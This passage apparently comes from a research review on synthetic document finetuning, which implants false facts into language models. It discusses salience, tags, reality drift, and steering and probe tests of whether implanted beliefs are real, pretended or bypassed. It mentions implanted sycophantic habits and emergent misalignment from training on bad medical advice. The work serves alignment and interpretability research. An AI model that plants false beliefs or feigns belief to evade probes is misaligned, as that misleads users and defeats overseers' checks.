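Salience is how readily a model brings up the implanted topic. Slocum and colleagues measured it with questions that were closely related to the topic, distantly related, or unrelated but containing words that might trigger it. One unrelated question, for the story about the ALS drug Relyvrio, asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson and mentioned committees and voting. Models trained on the documents without precautions mentioned their topics much more often than the original model did. The researchers counted a mention whether the model gave the true version or the false one,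 so the count measures salience rather than belief.

They also told the models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what it might be. The models sometimes named the implanted topic, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true, so naming it doesn't show that they knew the fact was false. The topic was prominent enough to come up either way. In the test where a model has to find the false claim in a text, it might likewise pick the implanted claim because it stands out.

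Both precautions in the standard pipeline reduce salience. The masked tag at the start of each document helped more than mixing in an equal amount of web text. Together they almost eliminated the models' ability to name the implanted fact when asked what they had been taught, without greatly weakening belief in it. The models still mentioned the implanted fact's topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

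Slocum and colleagues tried other ways to make the topic less prominent. Training on fewer documents worked but also weakened belief. Excluding larger parts of each document from the training loss sometimes weakened belief too. In a small Qwen model, penalising changes to its predictions on ordinary text worked, but less well than the tag did.

The tag also reduces reality drift. When Nutter and colleagues added it to their documents, the average belief of ordinary SDF models in made-up things fell from 58.8% to 27.7%, and their belief in fictional things from 51.7% to 25.7%. The probe's gap between real and made-up things recovered to about 23 points, not far below the original 30. Slocum and colleagues trained their main models with both the tag and the web text, so the untagged results probably exaggerate the drift in those models.

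But the tag made the trained habits weaker, by an average of 12.8 points in ordinary SDF models and 9.6 in grafted ones. Much of the loss came from one habit, praising research ideas from people who said they worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Its score in the ordinary SDF model fell from 40.5 to 12.4, while the model's belief in PRISM-4 fell only from 95% to 88%. Multiplying the weight changes by 1.5 raised the habit's score to only 21.1. Across all four habits, this scaling also raised belief in made-up things to about 70%, higher than without the tag.

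The best comparison with learned facts would keep the tag, measure how often each model raises the topic unprompted, and include implanted true facts that are equally prominent. Multiple-choice questions would also help, because they give the model less opportunity to bring up a prominent topic.

### Marks of the documents and of their timing

Some differences could come from how the documents present a fact. The documents often use words for surprise, which the adversarial probe probably picked up. Slocum and colleagues found that these words also affected what models said about themselves. When asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, models often named the implanted fact.

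A belief direction might also partly separate ordinary claims from surprising ones. An implanted fact could then start closer to "false" than a learned fact that the model believes no more firmly. Slocum and colleagues advise checking that the model writing the documents doesn't describe the fact as surprising. Researchers could also write two sets of documents about the same implanted facts, one with words of surprise and one without, and compare how the facts respond to steering after training on each set. Repeating this with true facts would show whether the wording also matters for them.

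Some features of the documents matter less. Slocum and colleagues varied whether the documents referred to well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or unnamed sources, and found no difference in belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, most clearly when the model had to compare full accounts of the true and false versions. Those accounts were quite technical, and perhaps the model was less able to connect them with what it had learned in plain words.

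Implanted facts might also respond differently because the model learned them after almost everything else it knows. This is partly why the adversarial probe's training data included implanted truths. A steering experiment could use the same control by implanting true and false facts together in one training run, so that neither group came last. It could also continue training the model on unrelated text and then test the facts again. If their responses moved closer to those of learned facts while their margins stayed the same, recency would be a likely explanation for the earlier difference.

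### How much training, and in what form?

An implanted fact might also respond differently because the model was trained on too few documents about it. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. On direct questions, belief in subtle and before-cutoff facts was high at 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious facts kept increasing with more documents.

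Egregious facts may be fragile partly because they need more training than plausible ones. If every fact gets 40,000 documents, a plausible one may have had far more than it needed while an egregious one is still being learned. More documents might remove some of the fragility. To find out, researchers could train each fact until it reached the same chosen margin and then compare how the facts responded to pressure or steering.

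Repeating a small set of documents does not always work as well as using a large one. With the number of training steps held constant, implanting plausible facts still worked well with far fewer unique documents, but implanting egregious ones worked less well. Belief in one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000. Varied documents also make a model better at applying a fact elsewhere, even when direct questions show no difference. Two implanted facts matched only on margin could therefore differ greatly in how many other beliefs support them.

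Reality drift depends much less on the amount of training. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen on one of the four habits, half a pass through the documents lowered its gap between real and made-up things from 87.4 to 34.8. After four passes the gap was 36.6, although the trained habit had become nearly twice as strong. Changing the adapter's rank from 16 to 256 also made little difference, with gaps between 26.8 and 36.0 for ordinary SDF. Drift is therefore likely even if researchers shorten the training to bring an implanted fact's margin down to that of a learned one.

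Training on conversations can implant facts as well as training on documents, if the model learns from both sides of the conversation. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model only on the assistant's replies in invented chats, the beliefs were weaker. In another version, a system prompt told the model that the facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. The replies it trained on supported the false facts, but the model stopped asserting them once the researchers removed the prompt. It had evidently learned to pretend when told to.

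The format also affects how strongly a grafted change works. Nutter and colleagues trained models on conversations containing bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave more widely. When they trained the chat model directly, it gave misaligned answers to 15.0% of unrelated questions. The grafted version gave almost none at normal strength, but gave them to 15.8% of questions when the researchers tripled the weight changes. A weak response in a grafted model may mean only that the weight changes need to be larger, so it is worth testing several strengths before concluding the belief is shallow.

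### Which distortions exaggerate a difference, and which conceal one?

Damage to the belief direction can exaggerate or hide a difference between implanted and learned facts, depending on which model researchers use to measure the learned facts. Suppose that without damage, learned facts would have a response slope of 1 and implanted facts a slope of 0.6, but finetuning halves every slope. The implanted facts then have a slope of 0.3. If researchers measure the learned facts in the original model, they will compare 0.3 with 1 and exaggerate the difference. If they measure both in the finetuned model, they will compare 0.3 with 0.5 and find a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.4. With slightly more damage, the difference would fall within a tolerance of 0.2, and the slopes could pass as equivalent.

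The ratio of the two slopes is 0.6 in both the undamaged and the damaged model, so it is a useful second measure if the damage affects both kinds of fact equally. Implanted true facts can help test that assumption. With probes, damage is more likely to hide a difference, because it lowers the readings for learned truths towards those of a half-believed implanted fact.

A prominent topic would mostly make implanted facts seem more firmly believed than they are. The model might return to 450°F after steering or an objection because so many documents repeated that temperature, even if its belief is weak. But when the task is to identify something false, prominence could make a firmly believed fact look disbelieved.

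Wording that presents implanted facts as surprising or recently learned would probably exaggerate any difference in how they respond, since most learned facts lack those features. Too little training would also exaggerate it, by leaving the implanted facts with smaller margins. Very heavy training might hide weak links to the model's other knowledge, because the model would have been trained on the answer so often that it could usually produce it without those links.

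The effect of general credulity is harder to predict. Credulity could raise an implanted fact's margin, making the fact look well established, or it could make the model quicker to accept a user's counterclaim, making the same fact look fragile. Testing the model on falsehoods it was never trained on, both as claims to judge and as objections to its learned facts, would show which effect was stronger.

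## What does a difference in response say about how a fact is represented?

If a cake model gives up 450°F sooner than it gives up a learned fact, any of several changes inside the model could be the cause. The simplest account is *weaker belief*: the model represents 450°F as it does a learned fact, but less strongly. On the *overlay* account, training added a new answer without erasing the old knowledge, so the model can still go back to 350°F. A third possibility is *pretence*, in which the model asserts 450°F while playing the role of someone who believes it. There might also be a *bypass*, an association that links the question to the answer without going through the belief direction. Or the model may represent the fact normally but have a *damaged direction*, so that the belief direction works less well as a research tool than it did before.

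The table lists, for each account, what we should expect to see if it were the full explanation. We deduced the entries from the accounts, and experiments have tested few of them.

| Account | Steering towards disbelief | Ablating the belief direction | Pressure | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker belief | Normal slope but a small margin, so the answer flips early | Removes the margin, as for a weakly held learned fact | Gives way like a weakly held learned fact | True, but less clearly |
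| Overlay | The old answer returns, not some other one | Hard to predict, since two stored answers now compete | Gives way mainly to cues for the old answer | Varies with context |
| Pretence | Little effect, since the model already treats the claim as false | Answer survives | Holds until something ends the act, then collapses | False, even while the model asserts the claim |
| Bypass | Normal slope or lower | Answer survives | Holds for familiar questions, fails in unfamiliar tasks | Only loosely tied to the answer |
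| Damaged direction | Low slope, for learned facts too | Weak effect, for learned facts too | Normal | True and false closer together for all facts |

### Which results would separate the accounts?

Weaker belief is the easiest explanation to check, because if it is correct, the difference will disappear when researchers compare facts with equal margins. If a difference remains, and finetuning has also lowered the slopes of learned facts, a damaged direction is the more likely cause.

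An answer that responds normally to steering but persists after ablation may indicate a bypass, although self-repair in later layers can produce the same results.

Questions in other languages give some independent evidence. Slocum and colleagues translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The SDF models gave the implanted answers as often as they did in English, although they had trained only on English documents. This rules out the crudest kind of bypass, a memorised English sentence. An association between ideas could still explain the result if the model turns the English and Spanish words for "cake" into much the same activation before it retrieves a temperature.

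Researchers can test for an overlay by implanting facts about events after the model's training cutoff, where it has no old answer. If implanted facts are overlays, these should respond like learned facts. A bypass or a damaged direction should affect them as much as any other implanted fact. The existing results favour overlay or weaker belief. The adversarial probe missed every after-cutoff fact, and egregious facts, which contradict the most old knowledge, were the most fragile under pressure. But damage could produce a similar pattern, because training a model on a false law of gravity might damage its belief direction more than training it on false news about a golfer.

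Researchers could reuse the deference test to tell an overlay from a weaker belief. The user would insist on 350°F in some conversations and on another temperature in others. Before the user objects, the model should favour 450°F over both figures by the same margin. Otherwise, it might give in to 350°F more often only because that figure was the closer rival. If the margins are equal and the model still gives in more often to 350°F, that would suggest the old answer survives. So would greater confidence in 450°F after removing any attention heads that still favoured 350°F.

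### Could the model be pretending?

If a model is pretending to believe an implanted fact, a probe should classify the claim as false while the model asserts it, and the model should return to its old answer once something makes it stop pretending. Most facts implanted by SDF show neither sign. The standard probe classifies them as true, and warning the model about its finetuning has little effect on them. Both results are more doubtful for egregious facts.

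Slocum and colleagues also trained models on documents that were labelled as false. They tried a general notice at the top of every document, a longer one that summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue, and one that announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief only in the egregious facts. When asked, the models could easily tell that the documents were false, so they either didn't use this ability during training or learned the content in spite of it.

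The same was true of invented chats that carried a notice in either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Only the chats whose system prompt told the model to pretend failed to implant even the plausible facts. A similar instruction at the top of documents fully blocked the egregious facts but only weakened the others.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction lets training change a role-playing part of the model without changing the part that normally produces truthful answers. If so, ordinary SDF doesn't teach this kind of pretence, because the facts it implants persist without any prompt.

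But there is another possible explanation. The system prompt contained the whole false story, so the model could learn to predict the assistant's replies from the prompt without much change to what it believed when the prompt was absent. A result from Sutradhar and Roger makes this plausible. They used prompt tags that state a fact without any instruction to pretend, and compared three learning rates (the size of each training step). With the tag present, all three rates produced the same level of belief. Without it, the lowest rate left belief where it had been before training, while the two higher rates made the model assert the facts. Merely stating a fact in the prompt can therefore keep the belief tied to the prompt, at least when the learning rate is low.

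That can't be the full explanation either, because the notices that summarised the false story also supplied its content, and training still implanted plausible facts. But those notices were on documents, so the missing control is a set of chats whose system prompt includes the story and labels it false, without mentioning pretending.

Two more results bear on whether SDF models are pretending. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that each false story was true. It did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its beliefs, whereas the SDF models still did well under that instruction. The researchers also asked models to rate how realistic the training documents looked. SDF models rated documents about their own implanted fact as more realistic than the original model did, and for two of the more plausible stories they rated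 them above ordinary web text. We would expect this from a model that believed the story, but training on those documents might have the same effect.

How a model behaves when asked to pretend is also a poor guide to how a trained persona would behave. In the role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the most thoroughly trained characters often stood by their false beliefs when challenged, although the probe's readings for those beliefs had risen only modestly. An implanted fact that survives an argument could be part of such a persona, so researchers need to check it with the probe as well.

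### When the probe follows the role

But a probe's reading can also change with the role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and trained a logistic regression on the activations at "Yes" or "No" to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

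In the researchers' first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The readings flipped, so that false answers to basic science questions looked factual. This suggested that the direction tracked which answer was expected in the conversation. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers with or without the game.

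Even the improved direction flipped in longer conversations. The researchers replayed a published dialogue in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which a chatbot talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. For example, the probe classified denials of having subjective experiences as factual at the start, and claims to have them as factual by the end. The effect was similar whether Gemma or another model had written the chatbot's lines. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

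So a model can take on a role deeply enough that the probe classifies the role's claims as true. Sturgeon and colleagues relate their study to a distinction the philosopher David Chalmers discusses between playing a role and having realised it. If a model always played a baker who was sure of the 450°F figure, used it in every task and represented it as true, then steering, ablation, pressure and probes would all give the results we'd expect if the model believed it. These tests can't distinguish a pretence that never lapses from a belief, and it isn't obvious that any difference would remain.

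For shallower roles, researchers could adapt Sturgeon and colleagues' contrast between falsehoods a character would have believed and those it would have rejected. A cake model that has taken on the role of an eccentric baker should also accept other eccentric baking claims absent from its documents, whereas one that has only acquired a belief about oven temperatures should become little more likely to accept them.

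### The inference can fail in both directions

Equal responses don't establish that the model represents two facts in the same way. Testing Sutradhar and Roger's models only with the tag present would have shown no difference between the three learning rates, although one model depended on the tag and the other two did not. Likewise, the unedited model that Slocum and colleagues told to pretend would have seemed to believe the fact if asked only direct questions. When two facts get the same response on a new kind of test, that rules out only the differences in representation that would have led to different responses on that test.

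Unequal responses are just as hard to interpret, because learned facts also differ from one another. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the model's representation of basic science stayed stable while its representation of facts about itself reversed, though neither kind of fact was implanted. They also found that steering along a single direction could have very different effects at different points in the same conversation. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a different response doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores the fact differently. A steering experiment should therefore test implanted and learned facts at the same point in equally long conversations.

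*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) refers to Quine and Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than those at the edge because so much else depends on them. We would therefore expect learned facts to differ in strength. The inverse square law is near the core, and the result of a state referendum is near the edge. An implanted claim about the referendum might respond like other facts at the edge but very differently from a law of physics. We could learn about implanting only by comparing the claim with other edge facts.

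Suppose the slopes of learned facts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and those of implanted facts average 0.7. With enough facts, researchers could be confident that the two averages differ. But if the slopes follow a bell curve, about one learned fact in six has a slope below 0.7. A slope of 0.7 for the cake fact therefore would not show that the model represents that fact in a special way.

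### Is "belief" the right word?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might have beliefs even though it is trained to predict the next word. They say that sceptics who rule this out confuse what training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we came to track what is true, at least some of the time, because it helped. A model might track truth for a similar reason. If it does, and this helps explain its outputs, then "belief" is a useful name for the representation.

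Their four conditions (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) come in degrees, and they argue that meeting one or two is not enough. In earlier work, they added sentences with "not" to the test for a probe that had classified more than 80% of common facts correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probe on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a representation of "true and easy to verify" or "believed by most Westerners" could be as consistent as a representation of truth.

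Steering can help test whether a model uses a representation as a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is some evidence that the representation functions as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that testing for use is hard in general, because what a believer does also depends on its aims. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief in opposite ways.

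Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation to be accurate only on questions that the model should get right, so an implanted falsehood doesn't count against it. Researchers can therefore use learned facts to test whether a direction qualifies as a belief direction, then test whether the implanted fact uses it too. If steering along that direction changed the model's responses about learned facts but not about the implanted one, we would have less reason to call the implanted one a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time, and the reversals within a single conversation make that question more pressing.

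Hase and colleagues doubt that a model has one set of beliefs to change. It learned from text by millions of authors who disagreed, so it may simulate what each author would believe. If so, an edit such as "the Space Needle is in London" doesn't specify whose belief should change, and it may not carry over to contexts where the model simulates someone else. They accept that later training for truthful, consistent answers might give a chat model beliefs of its own, but nobody knows how far it does. When an edit fails to spread to related questions, the cause could therefore be the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep any of its beliefs consistent, or its tendency to imitate its training text. Testing how well the same model draws consequences from learned facts would help assess the second possibility.

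They also see little reason to expect a small amount of next-word training to revise beliefs as a reasonable person would. To measure the difference, they trained a model from scratch on sentences about people and places in which some properties made others likely. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture was likely to be an architect. They then edited facts in the model and compared its probabilities for related facts with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same data and the same edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones.

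SDF avoids part of this criticism, because its documents supply the context, reasons and consequences that a one-line edit lacks. It still faces the problem of earth-shattering changes. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Nobody can say what a sincere believer should conclude. Egregious facts may look shallow partly because there is no agreed standard for how much they should change other beliefs.

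They also worry about measurement. A model can express 80% confidence in 450°F by giving that answer a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability of 100% to the sentence "450°F, I'm 80% sure". A margin calculated from the first few tokens would differ greatly between the two cases.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set aside what happens inside the model and ask whether talk of belief helps to predict what it does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, which player is the werewolf in a party game, and how a social science experiment turned out. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and the others asked for decisions, some of them framed as bets. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses.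 For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b depend on the prompt but not on the case, and b is positive. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. A model's stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power in the best models, which eases the worry about measurement for those models but not for weaker ones.

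This is good evidence that "belief" can be a useful description even if we don't assume that a belief is a direction in activation space. However, the evidence concerns uncertain questions rather than settled facts, and the prompts didn't argue with the models. The beliefs were also partly specific to the conversation. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had started from.

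Others think that models have nothing as definite as a belief, only a collection of belief-like tendencies that usually occur together. The best argument for this view is that the tests often give conflicting results, when we might expect them to agree if a single belief were behind all this behaviour. For example, one model solves physics problems with the inverse cube law and then identifies the same law as an error. The prompt-conditioned model shows almost no internal sign of falsity, yet gives up the claim under push-back more often than ordinary SDF models do.

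The disagreements can be consistent with a single belief, because the formula allows each prompt its own threshold. Suppose the gravity model's z has log-odds of 1, a is 0 for solving problems and −2 for defending the law against criticism, and b is 1 for both. The same belief would then lead the model to use the inverse cube law 73% of the time but defend it only 27% of the time. If one fact were firmer than another on one test but weaker on the next, that would count against a single belief.

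The evidence on that point is mixed. On most of Slocum and colleagues' measures, the original model's log-probability for a false claim predicted how firmly SDF implanted it, which suggests that the order is fairly stable. But in the prompt-conditioned model, before reinforcement learning, the facts that produced the fewest internal signs of falsity were no more likely than the others to survive push-back.
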